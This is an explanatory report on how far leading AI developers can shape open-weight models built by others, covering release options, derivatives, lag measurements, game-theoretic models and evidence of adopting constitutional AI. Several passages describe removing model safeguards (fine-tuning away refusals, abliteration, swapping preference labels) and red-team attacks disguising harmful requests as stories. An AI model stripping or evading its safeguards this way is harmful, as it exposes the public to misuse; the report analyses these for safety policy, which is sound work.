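# Whether leading AI developers can shape open-weight models built by others

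## What open-weight models are and where influence on them is possible

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Examples include the GLM models from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Together with the architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. People can use a closed model, such as Claude from the US company Anthropic, only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls.

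The most capable models on the market are closed, and other companies build most of the open-weight ones. A leading developer worried about misuse therefore has to consider models it neither trains nor runs. How much it can shape them depends on who can change a model's behaviour, and at what stage.

### What "open" covers

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of release options, from models a company keeps to itself to weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. The options in between are access through an API (a programming interface to a model on someone else's machines), APIs that also let customers train the model further, and downloadable weights. A developer loses the most control when it makes the weights downloadable. A customer who adapts a closed model through an API still does so on the developer's computers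 and under its rules, and the developer can end the arrangement.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally means that code, data and methods are all public. Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard for the term, and found that none included the required account of the training data. The models that do come with data and code are mostly research projects, such as Pythia and OLMo. In the lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert, who helped build OLMo, puts Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, since Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all. The missing data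 matters for influence because an outsider with only the weights, though able to alter the model freely, cannot easily check whether its developer followed a published safety method when choosing what to train on.

Licences differ too. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the Apache 2.0 licence. Both allow almost any use, modification and resale. Other developers write their own terms, which Lambert sorts into revenue thresholds above which a company needs a separate agreement, branding duties such as "Built with Llama", and lists of forbidden uses. He notes that courts have tested few of these terms. Users have largely ignored the branding duties, and bans on certain uses may have been ignored too. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A licence probably constrains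 a company with lawyers and customers more than an anonymous user, who has little to lose by breaking it.

### One model from training to use

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, shows where the chances to change a model lie.

An open-weight model starts with pretraining, the long main run in which the developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse them. Only the developer decides what goes into the collection, and it can leave out, for example, material on dangerous pathogens. Outsiders can influence this stage only through what they have already published, whether research that the developer's engineers read or text that ends up in the training data.

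Later training, or post-training, turns the base model into a usable assistant. It includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Z.ai built its next model, GLM-5.3, on the same base model as GLM-5.2. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", the company wrote on 14 August, in an announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, dates the release of the new weights to 4 September. A developer can therefore add new behaviour late, without repeating the expensive main training run, and a safety method published in spring could in principle be in a model by the end of summer. But anyone who has the weights of GLM-5.2 and enough computing power can also do further training of the same general kind, for whatever purpose they like.

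Before release, Z.ai could have held the model back, given auditors full access, or widened access in stages. It then put the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a website that stores and distributes model files). Bengio and colleagues write that no one can recall every copy of a model once its weights are released. The hub becomes the next control point, a place in the supply of models where someone can still inspect, refuse or withdraw a model. If Hugging Face takes a model down, many casual users will not find it, but a determined user can still get it from someone who saved the files.

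After downloading a model, a downstream developer (anyone who modifies a released model or builds a product on it) can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. They might adapt GLM-5.2 to legal drafting or to a language that large companies neglect. The result is a derivative, a model made from another model's weights by further training, merging or compression. Z.ai has no technical way to block derivatives and may never learn of most of them, including those whose makers have trained them to stop refusing requests.

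Compression is a less conspicuous change. Large models need costly hardware, so people store each weight with fewer bits, a process called quantization. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a copy with 8 bits per weight instead of 16 because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version to its users. To check that compression had not significantly weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. This check measured ability and did not show whether the compressed model refuses requests as reliably as the original. Often someone other than the original developer compresses the model. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other people's models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to figures from the platform's summer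 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research.

Someone then has to host the model, which means running it on a machine and answering requests. Z.ai and other companies do this for GLM-5.2, and any organisation with the hardware can do it privately. The host can add system-level safeguards, such as a separate program (a classifier) that screens requests and answers, or logs for spotting patterns of abuse. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, so they travel with the file. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and cautioned that the services of Z.ai or other hosts might give different results, especially on safeguards. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that an organisation hosting a model itself takes over the monitoring and content filtering that a provider would otherwise supply. A company with a compliance department may do this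 work, but nobody makes private individuals do it.

Finally, users can steer a model by wording requests cleverly. The provider of a closed model can notice this, close the user's account and fix the weakness for everyone at once. Z.ai can publish a fixed version of its open-weight model GLM, but it cannot make people replace the copies they already have.

After release, control therefore passes to hubs, hosts and downstream developers, each of which has some control over only the users who go through it. Most ordinary users go through at least one, because running a model of this size at home is impractical. Someone who wants the model without safeguards can avoid them all if they have the skill and the hardware.

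### Two meanings of "upstream"

An upstream developer is an organisation whose model, method or data another developer builds on. The word covers two relations that work quite differently.

One way developers influence models built by others is through the weights themselves. When Alibaba releases a Qwen model and others modify it, whatever Alibaba trained into it remains in the derivative until someone trains it out. The people modifying it don't have to agree with Alibaba's choices, or even know about them. Hugging Face held over 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, more than 170,000 of them derived from Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Most of the US open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to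 another format or adapted to particular chips, according to a Hugging Face finding reported in the financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026).

Some developers share only knowledge with the companies that build open-weight models. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude only through its own and licensed services, so no one can lawfully download a Claude model and modify it. Anthropic can publish a way of training models to be safer and hope that Z.ai, Alibaba or Moonshot AI will use it. Those companies may ignore the method, copy only the part that also improves their products, or apply it less carefully than its inventors did. This kind of influence has to come before a model is released, and it needs the other company's consent. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a partial exception, because a rival's model may pick up some of Claude's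 habits by training on its answers, whether or not Anthropic wants it to. A closed developer can also press governments to restrict open releases, which doesn't require rivals' consent but does require a government that is willing and able to act.

The two relations can combine. Suppose Anthropic publishes a method and Alibaba builds it into the next Qwen. Thousands of derivatives would then start out with its effect, though neither company had dealt with their makers. This is the most hopeful case for a closed developer, but it depends on Alibaba adopting the method and on the effect surviving whatever changes those makers apply to the weights.

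Several companies sell closed models and also release open-weight ones. OpenAI has released gpt-oss and Google has released Gemma, so both can build their safety methods into weights that others will modify. But those methods reach only the people who choose these models, and many people currently choose others.

### The present supply and its distance from the frontier

The leading open-weight families are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Western families include Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, the models of the French company Mistral and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight, measured by the amount of text processed. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers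 are mostly developers who compare models before choosing one, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of AI use in general, but these developers are also the people who build products on open models.

How far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones matters for influence because the lag determines how long a closed developer's restraint can keep a capability out of general circulation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest measurement, dated 3 December 2026. It measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The open-weight lag grows by a day every day and falls when a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days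 when its weights came out on 4 November.

An average smooths that out. The research group Epoch AI made the comparison for each day from January to late May 2026 and found a mean lag of four months. Epoch used a lenient rule, counting an open model as having caught up when the closed model was not significantly better. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

Both numbers may overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. Epoch AI observes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI scored it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI had built itself. CAISI judged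 GLM-5.2's overall level similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

The lag also differs by subject, and it is longer for cyber capabilities, where misuse is a serious worry. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, had measured four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. The overall lag is probably three to seven months, with the upper half of the range more likely for hacking and for tests that developers could not prepare for. In that time a closed developer can warn others, repair its own software and publish a safeguard, but withholding a model will not keep a capability scarce for long unless the open-weight developers hold back too.

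### What would count as influence

A leading developer has shaped someone else's open-weight model only if the other developer adopted its method, the effect lasts after the weights are public, and the result differs from what would have happened anyway.

Uptake means that one developer uses a method another developer published. A technical report that names the method is decent evidence of uptake, though it rarely shows how thoroughly the developer applied it. Similar behaviour in two models is weaker evidence, since both companies may have drawn on the same older research, or one may have trained its model on the other's outputs.

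After release, a safeguard can still have a large effect for most users but almost none against people who deliberately seek a model without safeguards. Most people use a model as they find it, usually through a host, so a refusal that works on the day of release may keep working for as long as the model is in service. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can fine-tune the weights or download a stripped model, a derivative from which somebody has already removed the refusals.

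A developer's influence depends on what would have happened without it. If Alibaba would have trained Qwen to refuse certain requests anyway, because Chinese regulation or its own customers demanded it, a US company's paper on refusals changed little. Similarly, when OpenAI keeps a model closed, the effect depends on whether a comparable Kimi or GLM is already available or a few months off. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small amount, can together add a great deal. A developer that justifies each release by pointing to the one before may be right about every increment and still contribute to a total risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

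## What theory predicts about influence and restraint

A closed developer that publishes a safety method needs other companies, which have their own commercial interests, to use it. Economic theory gives a rough idea of when they will, and of how much a developer achieves by holding a model back instead. The formal work is simple and most of its numbers are illustrative, so it is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for forecasting.

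### When a rival adopts a published method

Suppose Anthropic publishes a training method that makes a model refuse more harmful requests, and Alibaba considers it for the next Qwen. If Alibaba looks only to its own interests, it will adopt the method when

usefulness + customer demand + legal protection > compute + lost capability + delay.

Usefulness here means any improvement the method makes to the product itself. Customer demand is the extra business from buyers who want a safer model, and legal protection is the fall in expected fines, lawsuits and refused approvals. On the other side of the condition, lost capability includes harmless requests the model now refuses by mistake, and delay includes customers lost to competitors who ship first. Harm to strangers enters the condition only if a customer, a court or a regulator makes the company pay for it.

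Methods that make an assistant more reliable as well as safer should therefore spread easily. Cheap methods that fit into post-training should too, because a developer can still add them late. A company that learns late of a method for removing dangerous material from pretraining data must wait for its next base model to use it. Tamper resistance (how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails) is probably the least likely to spread. The developer pays for it before release, while most of the benefit goes to the public afterwards. Many customers also choose open weights because they can change them, and may not want a model that resists change.

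Publishing a method saves the rival only the cost of inventing it. Suppose the total gain from a method is B, the cost of using it is C and the cost of inventing it is R. Without publication, the rival uses the method if B is greater than C + R. With publication, B only has to exceed C. So publishing changes the outcome only when B lies between C and C + R. Rivals would have invented very profitable methods anyway, and they won't use methods that cost more than they return, however well documented. Uptake alone is a poor measure of influence, since the most widely used methods may be the ones whose publication mattered least. A publisher can do more by lowering C, for example by releasing working code and training data with the paper.

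### What partial adoption achieves

To illustrate how much a method could do if only some developers adopt it, suppose that ordinary open-weight models comply with 40% of harmful requests, stripped models comply with 100%, and stripped models account for 10% of use. Average compliance is then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%.

Now a leading developer publishes a method that halves compliance, and the companies whose models handle half of ordinary use adopt it. Models with the method handle 45% of use and comply with 20% of harmful requests. Ordinary models without it handle another 45% and comply with 40%. Including the stripped models, average compliance is 9% + 18% + 10% = 37%, a fall of nine percentage points. A user who picks a stripped model sees no change. Even if every other model refused every harmful request, the average could not fall below 10%.

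The calculation generously assumes that harmful requests are spread across models in the same way as other requests. If people with harmful aims prefer stripped models and send half of all harmful requests to them, the same method lowers average compliance only from 70% to 65%. Refusals may also drive people to stripped models. In the original example, average compliance would return to 46% if the share of stripped models grew from 10% to about 23% in response.

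A safeguard that skilled users can remove may still be worth having. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares releases with and without default safeguards, assuming that sophisticated attackers remove them and casual ones often don't. Roughly, the safeguards are worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter would do more harm than their obstruction of legitimate work. The paper's baseline assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce defenders' output by 13%. Nobody has measured how much harm would come from attackers who could act only if a model were easily available.

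### Games between a model's maker and those who adapt it

Adoption is one company's decision, but a released model passes through several companies. How much each invests depends on what it expects the others to do. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models this as a game between a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a domain specialist, who adapts it to a particular use.

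The two players first bargain over how to split the revenue. The generalist then pays to develop the model to a certain performance level, and the specialist decides whether to pay to raise it further. Revenue depends on the final level. In the paper's illustration, the generalist gets 80% of the revenue and builds the model to level 21, and the specialist improves it to 25. Revenue is also 25, so before costs the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5.

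The game can be solved by working backwards from the specialist's last move. For a broad class of costs and revenues, some splits lead both players to invest and leave neither able to do better without hurting the other. The players often still share even when one has far higher costs, because a player who takes everything leaves the other no reason to improve the product.

When there are many specialists, some contribute further work, some free-ride by selling the model as it is, and some abstain. A specialist free-rides when the model already earns more than it costs to bring to market but a little extra work would not pay for itself. The game models performance, but the idea also applies to safety. A downstream company that free-rides on safety helps preserve upstream influence, because it passes on whatever safeguards it received.

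Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add safety to the game, along with a regulator who moves first by setting minimum levels for either or both players. In the simplest version, which leaves performance out, the unregulated level of safety in the final product is

δr/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)r/(2c₁),

where δ is the generalist's share of revenue, r is the revenue that each unit of safety brings in, and c₀ and c₁ set how steeply the generalist's and the specialist's costs rise. If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the players split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5.

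Suppose the regulator now requires a safety level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, slightly below the product's current 0.5. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference in order to sell. Safety falls to 0.49, the generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005. The rule barely reduces safety in this case, but it shifts the cost of providing it to the specialist. For this version of the game, the paper proves that for every split that gives both players a share, some weak rule aimed only at specialists lowers safety.

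Requiring a safety level of 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the finished product has the opposite effect. Safety doubles to 1, and each player's profit rises to 0.25. Both players would have gained if both had invested more, but neither could trust the other to keep a promise to do so. The law makes that promise credible.

Under the formula, a published method that halves the generalist's cost of safety, c₀, raises the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.75. But the adoption condition still applies. If safety brings in no revenue (r = 0), neither player invests, and lowering the cost changes nothing.

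These games apply only partly to open weights because they assume that the specialist can only add to the generalist's safety, so no player can remove a model's safeguards. They therefore describe people who want a model without safeguards much less well than companies that build products. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that removing safeguards downstream can make rules on upstream developers ineffective.

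The players also share revenue, whereas a company that releases weights under the MIT licence has no claim on what others earn from them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) extends the game by replacing the open developer's share of revenue with a reputational gain that grows with the adapted model's performance. Such a developer has a reason to care about safety only as far as safety affects its reputation.

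### Does competition help?

According to the "race to the top" argument, a leading developer can change the market by adding a safeguard and showing that the safer model still sells. Customers start to expect the safeguard, regulators see that it is feasible, and rivals match it to avoid losing business or staff. In terms of the adoption condition, the leader has raised customer demand and legal protection for other developers.

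Sceptics reply that competition rewards dropping burdensome safeguards. If careful testing takes two months, the company that skips it releases its model first. If a model refuses borderline requests, customers who have legitimate reasons for making them go elsewhere. Commey describes a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the team ran a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

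The closest formal analysis partly supports the optimists. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. But the provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates are less than the full value of its work. Stronger competition can also reduce safety investment by shrinking the profits that would fund it.

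Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules do not backfire, and attributes the difference to the earlier game's cost function and its lack of direct competition between specialists. The backfiring result is therefore less robust than its proof might suggest.

Tsoy's result doesn't settle the dispute, though. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful, while the sceptics are talking about safeguards that do reduce usefulness. The provider invests in safety because it can charge more for access to a safer model, but a company that gives its weights away doesn't charge for access. The race to the top is most plausible for failures that hurt the paying customer, such as false advice or abusive replies. For help with hacking or weapons, where the victims are strangers, it probably also requires liability or regulation.

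### Holding a model back when others may not

A developer can also try to limit the spread of a dangerous capability by withholding its own weights. Suppose five developers have comparable models, and each independently releases its model with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 0.969. If one commits to abstain, the chance falls to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.938. The abstaining developer gives up whatever it would have gained from releasing and lowers the probability by about three percentage points.

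Restraint by one developer has more effect when the others are already reluctant to release. If five developers each have a 0.1 probability of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does falls from 0.41 to 0.34 when one abstains.

Developers watch each other, however, so their choices are not independent:

- **Imitation.** If one firm's abstention persuades the other four to be more careful, and their probabilities fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of a release drops to 0.76.
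- **Competition.** If the other four see a gap in the market and their probabilities rise to 0.6, the chance becomes 0.974. This is slightly higher than if the firm had never abstained.
- **A shared norm.** If all five follow one norm that permits release half the time, the chance is 0.5. But a single firm that abstains under such a norm changes nothing unless its decision affects what the others take the norm to be.

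A leading developer's restraint therefore matters mainly through its effect on other developers, and that effect can go either way.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents, any one of whom can take some action alone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, someone will take the action more often than is best if each follows its own judgement. The agent who acts tends to be the one who most underestimates the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much.

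Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of five well-meaning developers has an independent 20% chance of misjudging this. If each acts on its own judgment, the chance that at least one releases the model is 67%. If they released it only when a majority judged it safe, the chance would be about 6%. This lower risk is the appeal of the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues propose, which would discourage agents from acting alone in such cases.

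*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the effect is harmful on balance. A group that requires agreement can block a useful release because most of its members are too cautious. The argument for conformity is strongest when a mistake is irreversible, as with published weights. Real developers also have commercial reasons to release, so a theory that assumes they are altruistic probably understates how often one of them will.

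### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model's weights can be useful even if someone else is nearly certain to release a comparable model, because that release may come later. The delay from withholding alone lasts at most until the next comparable release, and it shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. If four rivals would each take a year on average, independently and with a constant chance of release each day, the first release would come after three months on average. Theft of the weights or distillation could shorten the delay further.

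The wait also differs from person to person. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model or find a foreign substitute, from defenders such as small security teams, who often can't. If the attackers find substitutes faster, restriction gives them a temporary advantage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that restriction without supervised alternatives can push users towards providers and private copies that nobody monitors. Withholding works much better against casual attackers, who have few other ways to get the capability.

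Across the 2,048 combinations of assumptions Commey tested, open weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, continued control in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. Commey does not conclude that release is generally better. The percentages are not probabilities, and they changed a lot when Commey changed the ranges of the assumptions.

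The best-developed proposal for using the time comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in software usually gives the software's maker 90 days to fix it before disclosing the flaw publicly. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI models in *The Oracle's Gambit*. In their game, a laboratory decides how long defenders have a new model before everyone else does. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and exploit it.

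In the game, giving only defenders early access to the model is better for both them and the laboratory than releasing it to both sides at once or withholding it from both. Simultaneous release preserves the attackers' shorter path, while withholding the model leaves both sides with the previous generation. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. A panel of language models estimated how much AI adds to each side in the game, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

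Landolt and colleagues' game has only one laboratory. Commey allows attackers to find a substitute elsewhere, and gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders finish in time:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ).

μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers need a little over a year. A four-month head start then succeeds about half the time, and a one-year head start about 70% of the time. If attackers need only three months and defenders need two years, a one-year head start succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. For a closed developer, paying for faster patching may therefore do more good than withholding the model for longer.

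## What open-weight developers say they have adopted

If the adoption condition holds, open-weight developers will adopt a published safety method mainly when it also improves their product. Their own documents are a first way to check this. Most major releases come with a technical report, in which the developer explains how it built and tested the model, or a model card, a shorter page on the hub that lists uses, limits and test scores.

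A developer that names another company's method in such a document almost never says how the model would have behaved without it. A citation is therefore evidence that the developer adopted the method, but the method's effect on the model usually remains unknown.

### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic published constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to make models less harmful. At the time, developers mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This takes a lot of human labour, and much of the reading is unpleasant when the prompts are harmful.

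Constitutional AI gives most of that work to a model:

1. People write a set of principles, the constitution. One might tell the model to prefer the answer that is least useful to someone planning a crime.
2. The developer gives the model harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbour's house. The model answers, criticises its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers.
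3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many new prompts. An AI judge picks the one that fits the principles better, and a reward model learns from these picks.
4. The developer trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the core technical difference from the older approach is that an AI ranks the answers, using principles written by people. Models trained on AI feedback have done better on some reasoning tasks and made up fewer facts, which gives companies reasons unrelated to harm to adopt the method.

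Developers can use constitutional AI for purposes other than safety. Anthropic's original principles were about harm, and it used people's choices between responses to train for helpfulness, but another developer can follow the same steps with principles about clarity or tone. So readers can't infer much about safety from a developer's statement that it uses constitutional AI unless they have some idea of which principles it wrote.

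### Models that judge their own answers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach", a method from Anthropic, for open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning can automatically reward correct sums and working code because a program can check them. No program can reliably check whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 itself vote on the quality of answers. The company credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, which rate answers to tasks that have no single correct solution.

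DeepSeek used constitutional AI to improve the model's general quality. It mentions "notable alignment effects" and expects that further principles could steer the model, but its description of the method includes no principles about harm or refusal rates for the model. This is the clearest case of a leading open-weight developer adopting constitutional AI by name, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic made DeepSeek's model safer. If the principles rewarded complete and useful answers, training on them could have made the model more willing to give harmful answers.

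DeepSeek had taken self-judging further by the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that a program cannot check, it replaced the conventional reward model with the model being trained, which grades answers against rubrics (written marking criteria). Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging, and DeepSeek says the method needs only a small set of human annotations. The stated aim is again better performance on tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek does not mention constitutional AI in this description, though the method resembles it. The report's table of contents lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none of safety.

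Moonshot AI built a similar system for Kimi K2 in 2025 and published some of its criteria. Kimi K2 writes several answers to a prompt and then, as a critic, compares them in pairs. The core rubrics favour answers that are clear and relevant, keep a conversation going, and stay objective without flattering the user. Two stricter rules forbid answers from opening with praise for the question or explaining why they are good. Moonshot added those rules so that the model could not raise its score with empty phrases. Moonshot lists safety among the qualities that the system should improve, but none of these published rubrics concerns harm. It also warns that, because the rules penalise hedging, the model may sound more certain than it should.

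Moonshot used a separate procedure for refusals. Its staff wrote prompts about subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. An attack model turned these into more devious requests, for example by hiding them in a story or an academic question. Kimi K2 answered, and a judge model decided whether the attack had worked. This procedure is clearly meant for safety and relies on AI feedback, so it is closer to Anthropic's original aim than the rubric system is.

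Even so, Moonshot does not cite the constitutional AI paper among its 92 references for Kimi K2. Its engineers may have taken the idea of using models as judges from Anthropic, from DeepSeek, or from the many other researchers who use it. Citations understate how far such a common idea has spread, and nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened if Anthropic had kept it secret.

Open-weight developers adopt other kinds of research quickly and openly. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which lets a model skip the less relevant parts of a long text and reduces the computation spent on attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2. DeepSeek replaced an entire stage of V4's reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model practises on its own attempts while specialist models correct it. It credits earlier work, including a 2025 publication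 from Thinking Machines Lab, a US company. Chinese developers clearly read foreign research and can build it into a large model within about a year. If they leave out a safety method, it is therefore probably not because they are unaware of it.

The word "alignment" can be misleading in these reports. Z.ai presents a new training system for GLM-5 as a way to "advance model alignment and autonomy", but the benefit it then describes is faster training. Many engineers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what users want, and refusing to cause harm is only part of that.

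### Anthropic's preference data in Llama 2

The best-documented reuse of a leading developer's safety work in an open-weight model is Meta's use of Anthropic's data to train the chat version of Llama 2. In 2022 Anthropic released a large set of human choices between pairs of answers. People chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used both kinds of comparison in training.

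Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims can conflict. For each comparison, the training minimises

−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m),

where r₁ is the reward model's score for the answer people preferred, r₂ is its score for the other answer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin m is larger when people had a strong preference. Ignoring the margin, if the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the penalty is about 0.13. If the scores are the wrong way round, it is about 2.13, so training pushes the reward model to agree with the people who made the choices. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score well. In this way, the judgements of people whom Anthropic had recruited influenced weights that Meta gave to the public.

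Anthropic's data supplied 122,387 comparisons about helpfulness and 43,966 about harmlessness, together just under 6% of the 2.9 million comparisons Meta lists. The harmlessness data had a disproportionately large role because Meta used all of it to train the safety reward model. The helpfulness data mainly served to improve general quality.

Anthropic's data probably had a modest effect on Llama 2. Meta started with public data, including Anthropic's, while it collected its own, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons. It kept the public data because it saw no harm in doing so and thought the variety might stop the assistant from exploiting weaknesses in the reward models. The finished safety reward model agreed with people's choices in 74.7% of test comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 64.5% of those from Meta's own safety data. These scores show that the reward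 model learned from Anthropic's data, but not how much more often Llama 2 refused harmful requests as a result. Meta was already paying for its own safety annotations and would very likely have trained a safety reward model anyway.

Citing the constitutional AI paper does not necessarily show that a developer has adopted its method. Meta cites it in the Llama 2 paper when describing how it generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a general training technique that does not require a constitution.

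Researchers have continued to use the data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes training a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on about 170,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, with a tenth set aside for checking. The aim was to study how to build better reward models, not to prepare a product. The work shows how easily outsiders can combine one company's published data with another's published weights without consulting either company. The same openness limits the data's value against misuse, because anyone can swap the labels to make a dataset that rewards the more harmful answer.

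### Trying constitutional AI on small open models

A published method may also work less well for other developers. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tried the self-criticism part of constitutional AI on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. They first removed the models' existing refusals with abliteration, which suppresses one direction in a model's internal activity, so that they could isolate the effect of self-criticism.

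Chacón Menke and Tan then gave each model 90 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer, and rewrote it. The researchers measured how often the original and rewritten answers were harmful.

The two Llama-based models improved most, and the reasoning version stopped giving harmful answers in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little. They often failed to notice that their first answer was harmful, and when criticizing it they sometimes suggested ways to make it more effective. Llama 3.1 usually noticed the problem but sometimes added a warning without removing the harmful content.

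The uneven results may partly reflect the abliteration, which cut Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, but hardly changed Llama 3.1's. Qwen2.5 might have criticised itself better without the procedure. The models also rewrote individual answers without being trained on them, so the results are better evidence of whether a small model can be its own critic than of what a full constitutional training run would achieve. A method that works on a closed developer's own large model may need considerable adjustment before others can copy it on their models.

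### Value documents and safety classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published long documents about how their models should behave. The current version of Claude's constitution, from January 2026, describes the character and priorities Anthropic wants Claude to have. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose. Both companies have waived copyright in these documents under CC0, so Alibaba or Moonshot could copy either document verbatim and train on it.

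Clear public examples of a rival adopting either document are hard to find. DeepSeek mentions neither when it describes how V4 learned to judge answers. One reason may be that each document ranks whose instructions a model should follow and puts its own developer first, so a rival would have to rewrite the most important parts. Chinese companies must also follow their government's content rules. A rival could still borrow individual passages without saying so, and the licence does not require credit.

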